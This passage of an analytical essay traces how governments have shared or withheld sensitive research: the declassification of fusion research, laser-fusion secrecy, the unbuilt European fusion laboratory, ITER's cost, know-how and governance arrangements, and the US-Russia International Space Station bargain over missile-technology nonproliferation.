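All three nuclear powers nevertheless began their magnetic fusion research in secret, in laboratories that were also working on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union was the first to disclose its work. In April 1956 the physicist Igor Kurchatov accompanied the Soviet leaders Khrushchev and Bulganin to Harwell and told his hosts that Soviet scientists had been working on controlled fusion for six years, according to ITER's *60 years ago*.

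That June the US Atomic Energy Commission (1956) approved a classified exchange of fusion information with Britain and asked for more study of declassification. In September the commissioners voted three to one to seek British agreement to a partial release. They proposed to publish the basic science unless it was critical to building a reactor, and to release reactor technology only if it was not critical.

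The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1228* (1956) record the commissioners' disagreement over opening fusion research. Harold Vance wanted more scientists working on fusion, to raise the chance of a major discovery or shorten the wait for a reactor. Willard Libby cited gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium whose basic theory the United States had published in 1945 while keeping the process technology secret. Lewis Strauss, the chairman, asked whether publication had improved the American process. Libby believed it had. Strauss replied that the Russians had probably developed their own process from the same information, and he voted no.

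Vance was describing p in the earlier formula, the extra progress that openness brings, and Strauss was describing s, the spillover. There was no joint facility to pay for and so no saving on construction, which meant that the extra progress alone had to be worth more than the spillover.

Over the next two years the British and American governments went further than the vote. They released most of their fusion work by January 1958. On 30 August, two days before a United Nations conference on atomic energy opened in Geneva, Strauss and Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, announced that the two governments were declassifying the rest. Strauss had opposed a more limited version of this policy. The governments also planned to let foreign scientists study at some of their fusion centres, according to the press report *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*.

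Participants at the Geneva conference presented just over 100 papers on fusion, 65 of them American, 14 Soviet and 9 British, and the Americans shipped four real fusion devices to the exhibition. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's anniversary booklet, IAEA (2008), participants discovered that the rival programmes had followed similar approaches in secret. That discovery cannot have been the main reason the three governments opened their research, because they learned the full extent of the duplication only by doing so, although they had hints from Kurchatov's speech and the secret exchange between Britain and the United States.

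The difficulty of fusion is a better explanation. In January 1958 Cockcroft told reporters he was 90 percent certain that Harwell's ZETA machine had produced fusion, but he soon had to retract the claim. Time's *Monster Conference* reported that even in September no country could be sure it had achieved controlled fusion on a laboratory scale. According to *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022), Felice Ippolito, who ran Italy's nuclear agency, wrote from Geneva that fusion was still at a "university stage". He thought this was probably why the Soviet delegates were so open about it and so tight-lipped on all other nuclear matters. That contrast within one delegation at one conference is good evidence that the subject mattered as well as the political mood. The mood also helped, because Khrushchev was promoting peaceful coexistence and Soviet science,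 and sharing fusion research served both purposes.

The United States gained more from the opening than Strauss had expected. By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission judged the Soviet fusion effort to be twice the size of the American one and well ahead in theory. In 1969 British physicists took their own laser to Moscow and used it to confirm that the plasma in the latest Soviet tokamak was as hot as its builders had reported. Western laboratories then switched to the Soviet design.

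### Lasers and the return of secrecy

The American delegation at Geneva declared that ideas about controlled fusion should never again be "born classified", meaning secret from the moment someone has them, as American law treats ideas about nuclear weapons. The first laser appeared two years later. In 1964 the United States classified research on lasers whose pulses carried more than 1 kilojoule, about enough energy to warm a cup of water by one degree, or whose power exceeded 100 gigawatts. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-23* (1969) classified all plasma work that used external inertial confinement or compression.

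These rules also applied to private researchers. In the 1970s two American physicists, a theorist and a businessman, believed they were close to generating power with lasers. According to Scienceline, the historian Alex Wellerstein blames their failure partly on government secrecy and partly on the limits of the technology.

The secrecy came off in pieces. The Federation of American Scientists, or FAS, has published the government's list of what it released and when.

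| Year | What the United States declassified |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Laser implosion of a pellet made of a single material |
| 1974 | Design and performance of multi-layered pellets |
| 1979 | The fact that trapped radiation can compress a separate fuel capsule |
| 1988 | The fact that fusion experiments with nuclear explosives had taken place in Nevada |
| 1990 | Simple hohlraum shapes, and sketches without dimensions |
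| 1993 | Most information on small laboratory targets |
| 1998 | Data from the Nevada experiments, for targets already unclassified |

The largest declassification, in December 1993, covered capsules that measure less than 1 centimetre and absorb less than 10 megajoules, and hohlraums at temperatures of up to 350 electronvolts, about 4 million degrees. *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (Physics Today, 1994) reported that the Department of Energy had noticed foreign researchers publishing results that American laboratories had obtained earlier and kept secret. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, had an advanced programme using indirect drive. By then, American scientists were losing credit for their own work because of secrecy that hid little from anyone else. The release was also part of a wider openness campaign by the new energy secretary, Hazel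 O'Leary, so foreign competition was probably not the only cause.

The information that stayed secret was harder for outsiders to discover. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) points out that facts learned from nuclear explosions can stay secret for a long time because few countries can stage them. The 1993 decision therefore kept secret capsules that contain fissile material or imitate a particular weapon, indirect-drive capsules at radiation temperatures above 400 electronvolts, data that would reveal how certain materials absorb radiation, and most output from classified computer codes. Moury's *Declassification Determination* later released the output of one such code, LASNEX, for unclassified targets.

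These exceptions now matter more than the size limits at the National Ignition Facility, the 192-beam laser at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. Its pulses carry roughly 2 megajoules, so its capsules cannot come near the 10-megajoule ceiling, and Livermore can publish its energy experiments in detail. The laser also serves the weapons programme, and experiments that address specific weapon designs remain secret.

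In 1993 France planned a 1-megajoule laser with two target chambers, one for classified indirect-drive experiments and one for direct-drive experiments by civilian researchers from the European Community. The CIA's *Science and Weapons Review* (1993) reported that the second chamber was meant mainly to attract European money towards an estimated cost of $600 million. The agency's analysts thought Europe was very unlikely to pay unless civilians controlled the facility, and that many European laser scientists would be reluctant to work at a military site. France could not persuade its neighbours to share the project, and the Laser Mégajoule it eventually built near Bordeaux belongs to the military division of its atomic energy commission. The laser has one target chamber, and academic groups get a share of the shots.

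### The European laboratory that nobody built

Magnetic fusion had no such military core after 1958, so it looked like a natural subject for another CERN, including to some of CERN's own managers. The case is close to an experiment because the host and nearly all the governments were the same ones that had agreed on accelerators five years earlier.

CERN took an interest in fusion partly to keep its staff. Its large accelerator was due to be finished in about two years, and its director general, Cornelis Bakker, and John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the machine, worried that their best people would then leave. Fusion research needed the same skill with magnets. France and Italy wanted to catch up with the three leaders. François de Rose, president of CERN's Council, favoured working with Euratom, the atomic energy community that France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands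 and Luxembourg had just formed. On 31 May 1958 officials of the two organizations agreed to set up a joint study group, with Euratom paying two-thirds of the cost. One question for the group was whether Europe needed a common fusion centre.

Britain led the objections from CERN members outside Euratom, taking what Curli calls a "minimalist line". It was the most advanced country in Europe in fusion, had tested its first thermonuclear device a year earlier, and saw little to gain from partners so far behind. It also hoped for commercial advantages from reactors and did not want other countries to share in its privileged arrangements with the United States, with which it signed a new nuclear defence agreement on 3 July. Sweden and Switzerland, both neutral, feared that the public would connect fusion with the hydrogen bomb and think worse of CERN.

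On 27 June the Council decided to form its own study group, the CERN Study Group on Fusion Problems. Euratom could send observers, but the group could not do research or make binding decisions. One British adviser conceded privately that the French and Italians might regard this as sabotage.

The group met three times under Adams between September 1958 and March 1959 and did not recommend a joint laboratory. Britain was meanwhile planning a national laboratory. In December 1958 its atomic energy authority received a recommendation to combine the unclassified fusion work from Harwell and from Aldermaston, the weapons centre, at a separate site. This became the Culham Laboratory near Oxford, built between 1960 and 1964. Adams became its director-designate in August 1959 while still chairing the European group. Moving the open research away from the weapons centre made it easier to recruit foreigners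 and work with them, but Britain kept control of the laboratory.

Britain was willing to cooperate with some countries. During the Geneva conference, its officials agreed with the Americans on a close and continuing joint effort in basic research, as a letter from the Atomic Energy Commission (1958) to Cockcroft confirms. Within one summer, Britain had published its fusion results to the world, deepened its exchanges with the one Western country ahead of it, and refused to pool its work with those behind it. Grieco's formula would predict much the same pattern, since a joint laboratory would have trained competitors for years.

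British self-interest is only part of the explanation, since others at CERN had reasons to protect the laboratory's money and staff. Werner Heisenberg, the German representative on its scientific committee, warned that plasma physics would need a costly new machine, and Scandinavian physicists feared that it would take resources from particle physics. By the end of 1959, plans for new accelerators had also given CERN's engineers enough to do, which removed the original motive for plasma research.

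Scientific uncertainty was another argument against a central laboratory. Physicists had known in 1952 what kind of accelerator they wanted, but in 1958 nobody knew which of several magnetic fusion devices would work. A common machine would have been a large bet on one of them, whereas small national experiments could try them all. The United States had spread its own programme across four main laboratories.

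The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from Euratom, where Britain had no vote. Euratom's experts had already chosen to fund existing national laboratories through contracts, and the six members continued to do so after CERN withdrew. They could have built a joint laboratory without Britain but didn't. Britain's opposition therefore explains the study group's lack of power better than it explains why no joint laboratory was built.

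British attitudes to collaboration changed as the machines grew. In 1968 Culham's director still saw no pressing need for a central facility like CERN's. Two years later the British authority concluded that closer collaboration was becoming important because fusion would soon require very large equipment. Britain joined the European Community, and with it Euratom, in 1973, and the Joint European Torus, a shared tokamak, started up at Culham in 1983. The rising cost of a machine was probably a major reason for the change, as the formula implies, but Britain had also lost its lead to Soviet tokamaks and changed its policy on Europe.

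### As power plants come nearer

If magnetic fusion was easy to share because it was far from commercial use, governments and companies should become more guarded as a working power plant gets closer. The know-how that spills over would then be commercial, with little military value but a lot of money at stake.

Private investors already behave as if a market for fusion were near. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, out of $14.24 billion over six years, according to a survey of 56 firms in World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). The annual figure was up 69 percent, and the industry's first company had gone public, according to Marshall's *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (2026). A company that answers to shareholders has less reason than a public laboratory to publish the details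 of its magnets.

Governments have also put new money into national programmes. In June 2025 Britain pledged £2.5 billion over five years, including funds for a prototype power plant in Nottinghamshire. A month later China launched a state-owned fusion company with registered capital of 15 billion yuan, about $2.1 billion. In June 2026 the US Department of Energy published a plan for commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s, intended to strengthen American leadership in a global race (Xinhua, *U.S. releases roadmap for fusion science, technology*, 2026). But the administration had asked for a cut of roughly $40 million in fusion spending for fiscal 2027 (Marshall, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*, 2026).

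Britain also pulled back from pooling its research in 2023, when it decided not to rejoin Euratom's research programme and to spend up to £650 million on a domestic one instead. But Brexit is the obvious explanation, since Britain had left the programme when it left the European Union.

So far the change is mostly in where new money goes. Magnetic fusion remains unclassified, and the United States and China are still partners in ITER. National spending can complement a shared machine, so it is only indirect evidence that openness is shrinking. It is also unclear how close fusion power is to market. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would control fusion within two decades, and no company has yet shown that it can sell fusion power.

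## Dividing the construction among rivals: ITER

By the mid-1980s, fusion researchers needed a tokamak much larger than the Joint European Torus to show that fusion could work as an energy source. ITER, under construction at Cadarache in southern France, is meant to release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Its members, which include the United States, Russia and China, each build parts of the machine at home and ship them to the site.

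### From a summit to a site

The idea of a joint reactor predates the summit usually credited with it. In 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed that working together on fusion could ease tensions, which led to INTOR, a study for an international tokamak. ITER (2025) recounts that teams from the national programmes met in Vienna two to four times a year, but INTOR was loosely organized and never reached the design phase.

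In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met for the first time, in Geneva. The last item of their joint statement called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. Both leaders wanted to show that relations were improving. Fusion was a safe choice because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had declassified magnetic fusion research in 1958, and a power plant was still decades away. INTOR merged into ITER in 1987.

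The United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Japan and Euratom designed the reactor together under the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their first full design, from 1998, was for a 1,500-megawatt machine that cost more than they were willing to pay. The United States left over the cost after Congress ended its funding, at a time when Russia was weak and magnetic fusion had almost no military value. The other three cut the power to a third and the cost to about half, and finished the new design in 2001. The American departure shows that a leading state can turn down a project with little spillover simply because its own gain looks too small.

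Euratom, Japan, Russia and Canada began talks on construction in November 2001, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). The United States returned and China joined in February 2003, and South Korea followed in June. Canada withdrew that December, and India became the seventh party two years later.

Europe wanted to build the reactor at Cadarache, and Japan wanted it at Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. The parties were deadlocked for a year and a half until June 2005, when Europe got the reactor and compensated Japan. Each side agreed to put €339 million into joint fusion projects on Japanese soil. Europe also promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general, accept extra Japanese staff, and let Japanese suppliers make some of the parts Europe owed, worth about 10 percent of the construction cost. Japan therefore received roughly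 twice as much manufacturing work as its own share would have brought. The side-payment ended the kind of hard bargaining that Fearon expected over a long-lived facility.

### What each member pays and gets

The parties agreed that Europe would cover up to 50 percent of the estimated construction cost and the other six members up to 10 percent each. These shares total 110 percent because they include a 10 percent reserve that the members can release only unanimously. Without the reserve, Europe pays 5/11 of the cost and each other member 1/11, which Nuclear Engineering International gives as 45.6 and 9.1 percent. Europe will pay 34 percent of the operating costs, Japan and the United States 13 percent each, and the other four members 10 percent each.

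Each member other than Europe pays one-eleventh of the construction cost and gets the same access to research results as Europe. It also gets manufacturing orders for its own industry and a share of the staff posts. As host, Europe gets the machine itself and most of the local work, but has to provide the land, adapt the roads from the port and pay for an international school for the staff's children.

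The voting rules of the ITER Council, the governing body, prevent any one member from dominating. During construction Europe has three votes and the other six members have one each, and a decision needs six of the nine. Europe therefore needs three partners to pass anything and cannot block a decision the other six support. But the total budget, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members require unanimity. At CERN, a simple majority of states can adopt the budget.

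The planners intended more than 80 percent of the construction resources to be in-kind contributions. They divided the machine into about 90 procurement packages, and each member places the contracts for its own packages through a national office called a domestic agency. Members also pay some money, and in 2023 the project received €541 million in cash and only €82 million in kind, according to ITER's financial report.

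In-kind payment appeals to governments because the money goes to their own companies. It also protects each member from the others' overruns, since a member gets credit for the agreed value of a component, whatever it costs to make. The drawback is that nobody has a reliable figure for the project's total cost.

### Several countries learning to make the same part

ITER's members split the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma, between Europe and South Korea. A single buyer would probably have ordered all nine from one manufacturer. The large magnets that surround the vessel use superconducting cable, which carries current without resistance when cold, and six of the seven members made some of it.

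Such duplication is expensive because each country must set up its own production line and pass its own tests. The members accepted the expense because they wanted their companies to be able to build fusion power plants later. Russia is making 25 of the machine's systems, and *俄庫爾恰托夫研究所所長：俄方代表將在ITER管理機構中擔任多職位* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, calls a domestic superconductor industry the greatest benefit of taking part. A state outlet has reason to praise the project, but the claim fits the way the members divided the work.

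So the members treat spillover, normally the drawback of sharing, as part of what they are paying for. In Grieco's terms, know-how that every member acquires leaves no gap between them. In practice, a country with no superconductor industry learns more than one that already has one. But the more advanced members could tolerate this while the know-how had little military use and there was no market yet for fusion plants.

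### The rules on know-how

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, distinguishes what members invent while working on ITER ("generated" intellectual property) from what they bring to it ("background" intellectual property). The table shows what a member owes the others when its contribution contains either kind.

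| Type of know-how | For publicly funded fusion research | For commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for ITER | A free, irrevocable licence | A licence on terms no worse than outsiders get |
| Background, not secret, needed for ITER | A free, irrevocable licence | Best efforts to license it or supply the part |
| Background trade secrets needed for ITER | Best efforts to license them or supply the part, for payment | Best efforts to license them or supply the part |

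The ITER Organization, which runs the project, can use trade secrets that companies developed outside the project free of charge to build, operate and repair the machine, but must keep them confidential. A company can therefore supply a component without giving its manufacturing secrets to a Chinese or American competitor. The company has less protection for methods it develops during the project, which the other members can license. The treaty counts know-how as intellectual property only if someone has documented it, so the rules don't cover the skill of an experienced welder.

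Article 20 of the ITER treaty requires members to use anything they receive or generate through the project "solely for peaceful purposes", and forbids them to pass it to third parties for weapons. What they develop independently is exempt, as at CERN. The treaty sets up no inspectorate to check compliance. No member has to transfer anything contrary to its own export control laws, so each government can withhold sensitive items.

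Those are light rules for a nuclear facility. The European Commission's memorandum notes that fusion involves no fissionable material, which removes the most obvious route to a bomb. Some risk remains, because some warheads contain tritium and neutrons from a fusion reactor could turn uranium into plutonium. But every founding member except Japan and South Korea already had nuclear weapons or, in Euratom's case, included states that did.

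### Why members rarely gain by leaving

Any member except Europe has been able to give notice of withdrawal since 2017, when the treaty had been in force for ten years. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year. The member still owes its whole contribution to construction and, if it leaves after operations begin, its share of the cost of dismantling the machine. Licences already granted remain in force, so a departing member cannot take its technology back.

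A government that left today would save little beyond its share of future running costs, and would lose its vote and its place in the experiments. The United States found it much easier to leave in the 1990s, when the project was only a design. The treaty also contains no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia has kept its seat despite European sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports.

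### One sector from Italy to the pit

The last vacuum vessel sector reached Cadarache in the autumn of 2026. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) describes its manufacture and delivery. Two Italian workshops, Westinghouse's in Monfalcone and Walter Tosto's in Chieti, made the segments, four to a sector. Welders joined the four into a 440-tonne wedge more than 14 metres high, with over 1.6 kilometres of welding and tolerances of a few millimetres. The sector travelled by ship from Monfalcone to the French port of Fos-sur-Mer, then by road to Cadarache.

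At the site, workers combine each sector with a thermal shield and two superconducting magnet coils to form a module of about 1,100 tonnes, which a crane lowers into the tokamak assembly pit. The module lowered on 25 and 26 November 2026 was the first that had to fit between two already in place. It had as little as 48 millimetres of clearance on either side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Hochwarth's *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (2026) explains that once all nine modules are in, twelve robots will have to weld the sectors into one vessel without distorting it.

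Only the finished sector and the information needed to fit, run and repair it have to cross the border. The workshops keep their tools, staff and any trade secrets they had before the project. This is close to a clean interface, but some manufacturing know-how crosses borders too. Marc Lachaise, who runs Europe's domestic agency, said the agency had built on what South Korea learned from making the other sectors. South Korea delivered its first sector in 2020 and its fourth in 2024, and Europe delivered all five of its own within about two years.

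### Defects, delays and the bill

Parts from different factories have to fit together at their edges, but in 2022 the ITER Organization reported that the edges of the first vessel sectors, all made in South Korea, deviated too far from the design for the welding robots to join them properly. Corrosion had also begun to crack cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which protect the cold magnets from heat. In 2023 workers lifted the only module then in the pit back out for repairs. According to Inspenet, the Council was still following the sector and shield repairs in June 2024.

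Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024) describes the new schedule that the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, proposed at that meeting. The original date for first plasma was 2018, and in 2016 the Council moved it to 2025. The new plan dropped the early test and aimed for research with deuterium fuel in 2035.

ITER's latest delay pushed back the start of experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for its main goal, by four years, from 2035 to 2039. This is a fairer measure of the delay than the ten-year slip in first plasma, from 2025 to 2035. The 2025 plasma would have been a brief trial in an incomplete machine, followed by years of further assembly, while the machine should be ready for serious research in 2035.

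The cost is less certain. Voltgrid News, citing the trade service NucNet, gives €22 billion for the whole project. But *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion. Europe's contribution cannot exceed the total, so the two figures must cover different items or periods. If €25.8 billion were exactly 5/11 of the total, the total would be about €57 billion. This is only a rough guide, because wages and prices differ between members and Europe has extra duties as host.

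Assembly has recently gone well. When the Council met on 25 and 26 June 2026, five of the nine vacuum vessel modules were in the pit, and a crew had just positioned the sixth and last main module of the central solenoid, the tall magnet in the middle of the ring. ITER (2026) reported that a facility for testing magnets at low temperature had started operating, and that the French nuclear regulator had agreed to exempt the vessel from rules on pressure equipment, which saves time and money. The sixth vessel module followed in July, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). After the seventh lift in November, the project expected to install the last two by spring 2027.

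### Sharing or difficulty

Critics often blame ITER's delays on its division among seven members, and simple arithmetic gives some support to this view. If each of seven suppliers has an 80 percent chance of delivering on time, the chance that all seven do is 0.8^7, or about 21 percent, and ITER's ring-shaped vessel cannot hold a plasma with a sector missing. A national project with seven contractors faces the same odds, but its manager can fine a slow contractor or hire another. ITER's director-general cannot move work from one member to another without the consent of both. Europe and South Korea gave that consent in 2016, when South Korea took over two sectors originally assigned to Europe.

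The defects seem to have come more from technical difficulty than from sharing the work. Pipes can corrode in any country's machine, and one country made all the misshapen sectors, so a mismatch between two national designs did not cause them. Nobody had built a vessel of this size to such tolerances before. But sharing probably slowed the response, because the organization that had to assemble the sectors had not ordered them.

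Large scientific machines can run late even when one government owns them. The National Ignition Facility opened in 2009, several years late and at about three times its original price. The Joint European Torus belonged to many governments and started up roughly on schedule. Its members paid mainly in cash, and a central team placed the contracts. Sharing the cost therefore need not delay a project, but dividing the manufacturing probably does. ITER's members divided it because they wanted to learn how to make the parts.

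ITER's performance since 2024 also suggests that seven members can run a project together. The same governments, under the same treaty, finished 2025 somewhat ahead of schedule and below the planned cost, according to ITER (2025). But that plan was only a year old, and most of the components that had caused the trouble were already on site by then.

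## Admitting one rival and excluding another: the International Space Station

The United States is building ITER with both Russia and China, but of the two, it shares the International Space Station only with Russia. The rockets that supply the station use much of the same technology as long-range missiles, which Russia and China both already had when the question of their membership arose. Since the technology was the same in both cases, differences between the two countries must be the main reason the United States included one and not the other.

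### A project short of money

In 1984 President Reagan announced that the United States would build a space station and invited its allies to take part. Some Europeans were wary. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Cold War Politics Shaped the International Space Station*, which draws on the historian John Logsdon's *Together in Orbit*, reports that some of them called their earlier work on the American space shuttle a "stupid" mistake that had undermined Europe's independence in space. Canada, Japan and ten European states still signed up in September 1988.

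Five years later, after repeated redesigns and cost increases, the United States had launched no part of the station. In June 1993 a proposal to cancel it failed in the House of Representatives by one vote. Russia had a working station, Mir, and reliable spacecraft, but could not afford a successor. On 2 September 1993 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, announced that their countries would build a station together. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the cost and speed up construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*, and promised Russia $400 million over four years.

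The money also paid for practice on Mir, Russia's existing station. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the terms signed in December allowed up to ten shuttle flights to Mir and gave American astronauts 24 months aboard. For the new station, Russia would supply a module with living quarters and engines (now called Zvezda), Soyuz capsules as lifeboats, and Progress cargo ships to bring fuel and push the station back up as it lost height.

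*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a 1995 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, warned that the station could not be finished unless Russia delivered its share. The warning was justified. In January 1998 the two space agencies planned to launch the Russian module Zvezda that December and have a crew aboard a month later. Russia was slow to pay the builders, and Zvezda did not reach orbit until July 2000. The first crew moved in on 2 November, 22 months late. But Russian spacecraft kept the station going after the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 and the United States was unable to launch astronauts for two and a half years.

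### Paying Russia not to sell

Washington also worried that Russian rocket technology would spread to other countries if nobody in Russia paid for it. In 1991 Russia had agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, along with the know-how to make them. The United States argued that India could use the technology for missiles. It wanted Russia to observe the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier countries restrict exports of missiles and missile technology.

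Russia and India replied, with some justification, that the engines were useful only for peaceful purposes. Liquid hydrogen boils at −253 °C, so an army cannot keep a missile fuelled with it for months. India had also tested its Agni ballistic missile in 1989 without a cryogenic engine.

In July 1993 Russia gave way, agreeing to follow the missile rules from 1 November and halt the transfer to India, according to an American statement published by the Federation of American Scientists. Russia and the United States also agreed to work together in space, including on a station. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported that members of Russia's parliament accused the government of trading the country's interests for American political support.

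Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, defended the decision to drop the Indian contract at a parliamentary hearing. He said that staying on good terms with the United States would bring in about $600 million, while the contract would bring in only $350 million, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). Dropping the contract would also remove a potential competitor in the launch business.

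In the earlier model of side-payments, the laggard pays the leader for access. Here the leader, the United States, paid Russia, partly to keep technology from reaching third countries. Russia already had intercontinental missiles and more experience of long spaceflights than the United States, so sharing a station would teach it little of military value. Refusing to share was riskier, because unpaid Russian engineers might have found work in countries that wanted missiles. Lieshout's criticism of Grieco applies here, since the deal looks much better compared with that outcome than with one in which Russian know-how stayed in Russia.

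By 1995 NASA planned to buy nearly $650 million in Russian goods and services over four years. The Office of Technology Assessment called this by far the largest transfer of American public funds to Russia. It expected the money to keep Russian engineers employed and so discourage them from taking their skills abroad.

### Whether the bargain worked

Russia formally kept its promise about India by renegotiating the contract and selling India seven engines without the technology. But Indian space scientists said that colleagues had already obtained the drawings from Russian experts, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. The Indian government put 3.35 billion rupees ($108 million) into developing its own engine, which it expected to have in four years, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*. The engine first flew successfully in January 2014. The lack of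 Russian help probably delayed India by years, and if the scientists were right about the drawings, having them was not enough to prevent the delay. However, the gain in security was small because India's missiles did not need the engine.

Iran was a harder test. Russia formally joined the missile regime in 1995, but reports the next year described Russian organizations supplying Iran with missile guidance, engine technology, materials and training. *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (Squassoni and Smith, 2005) recounts that Iran first flew its medium-range Shahab-3 missile in 1998, and that the director of the CIA told senators Russian help had advanced Iran's programme further than analysts had estimated. It also reports that the United States sanctioned seven Russian organizations that year and three more in January 1999.

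Some of the suspects belonged to the industry that NASA was paying. Congress responded with the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which both houses passed unanimously and President Clinton signed in March 2000. The act barred station payments to the Russian government and its space agency, with narrow exceptions, unless the president certified three things:

- Russia's policy was to oppose the spread of such weapons to Iran.
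- Russia was making a sustained effort to prevent transfers.
- Neither the space agency nor any organization under it had made a transfer for at least a year.

NASA paid Russia about $800 million between 1994 and 1998. Neither Clinton nor George W. Bush had made the certification by 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008) notes a widespread belief that no president could have made it truthfully.

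Some evidence suggests that the bargain and the later ban helped. In 2003 the State Department credited cooperation with Russia for improvements in its export laws, and reported that Koptev had tightened security at many of his agency's organizations. By 2005 Iran still had not fielded the Shahab-3 in quantity, although analysts had expected it to do so earlier. But the CIA reported that Russian organizations were still supplying Iran's missile programme in 2003 and that Russia enforced its laws laxly.

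NASA's payments went to only one part of the Russian state. Russia's atomic energy ministry had a contract to finish a nuclear reactor in Iran for at least $800 million, about as much as NASA paid for station work in five years. Losing NASA's money would not have hurt that ministry. The strongest argument for the bargain is that it kept rocket engineers from emigrating, but this is also the hardest to check, because nobody knows how many would have left without the station.

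Congress had meant to use access to NASA's money as leverage over Russia, but the United States then came to depend on Russian spacecraft. Under a 1996 agreement, Russia owed NASA the use of 11 Soyuz capsules, and the last of them was due to return in April 2006. NASA had cancelled its own lifeboat and planned to retire the shuttle in 2010. Without paid Soyuz seats, Americans could have visited the station only while a shuttle was docked there, and after 2010 not at all. In November 2005 Congress therefore allowed payments to Russia for the station until 2012. In September 2008, a month after Russia's war with Georgia, it extended the exception for Soyuz flights to July 2016.

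### Connecting hardware without handing over designs

Under NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), each agency designs, builds and pays for its own modules. They jointly write and sign "interface control documents", which specify how the parts connect. This is a nearly pure example of a clean interface, because a partner has to know details such as the shape of a docking port and the voltage of a power line, but does not need the drawings for the engine behind the wall. According to Aerospace America, engineers made very few physical checks on the ground of the fit between different partners' hardware, and the pieces still came together well in orbit.

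The first module, Zarya, was an exception to the rule that each side built its own. A Moscow factory made it and Russia launched it, but the United States paid for it and owns it.

Interfaces limit what partners learn about making equipment more than what they learn about operating it. Crews train in both countries, and each agency provides simulators, mock-ups and mathematical models of its modules. An American astronaut must know how to run and repair Russian life-support equipment, but not how to make it. The station therefore protects know-how fairly well, since partners can use it without learning how to reproduce its sensitive parts.

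Export rules also limit sharing, because NASA and its contractors need government authorization before they give foreign engineers controlled technical data. ESA's *International Space Station legal framework* explains that under the 1998 intergovernmental agreement, agencies mark sensitive data with the conditions for its use, but must exchange whatever is needed to operate the station safely. The rules also hindered the work, and the Office of Technology Assessment listed looser export and customs laws in both countries among the conditions for success.

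The 1998 agreement divides the station legally along the same lines as its hardware. Each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers and over its own nationals. An invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan. The partners also agreed not to sue one another for most kinds of damage. ESA's *Patents and space related inventions* calls the result "more a combination of nationally owned space elements" than a truly international station.

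National ownership also settled an argument about military use. The US Department of Defense insisted on the right to conduct national security work in American modules without foreign approval, while Canada, Europe and Japan wanted an exclusively peaceful station. They compromised by letting each partner decide what "peaceful purposes" means in its own modules (Cline, Finarelli and colleagues, *Beyond the ISS*, 2013), so they never had to agree on what counted as military work. The United States would need Europe's consent for a military experiment in the European module, but not in an American one. CERN's members, by contrast, had agreed to keep military work out of their whole laboratory.

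The partners share laboratory space and resources according to what each supplies.

| Partner | Share of its own laboratory space | Share of power and crew time outside the Russian part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% | 76.6% |
| Japan | 51% | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% | 8.3% |
| Canada | No laboratory | 2.3% |
| Russia | 100% | Keeps what it supplies |

The United States gets 46.7 percent of the European and Japanese laboratories in return for services such as power. Canada, which built the robotic arm, gets 2.3 percent of each American, European and Japanese laboratory. The Russian segment is almost a separate station. Russia keeps all of its own laboratory space, runs its own control centre in Moscow and has no share in the other partners' laboratories, though the two segments depend on each other to stay in orbit.

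The partners settle most debts by barter because they expected their parliaments to dislike sending money abroad. In exchange for a shuttle launch of its Columbus laboratory, Europe paid European companies to build two connecting modules for NASA. Cline and colleagues note that barter works only if partners judge whether a trade is fair overall rather than try to match dollar values. Rubio's *The Space Contract* describes how NASA also bartered with a company, obtaining a Soyuz seat in 2021 in exchange for a seat on an American spacecraft in 2023. ITER's members also pay largely in finished components, but they put them into one machine that no single member owns.

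The agencies aim for consensus. If they cannot reach it on a technical question, NASA's representative decides, but a partner that disputes the decision need not apply it to its own modules while consultations continue. This gives the United States more formal power than any member has at CERN or ITER, while protecting the other partners' property.

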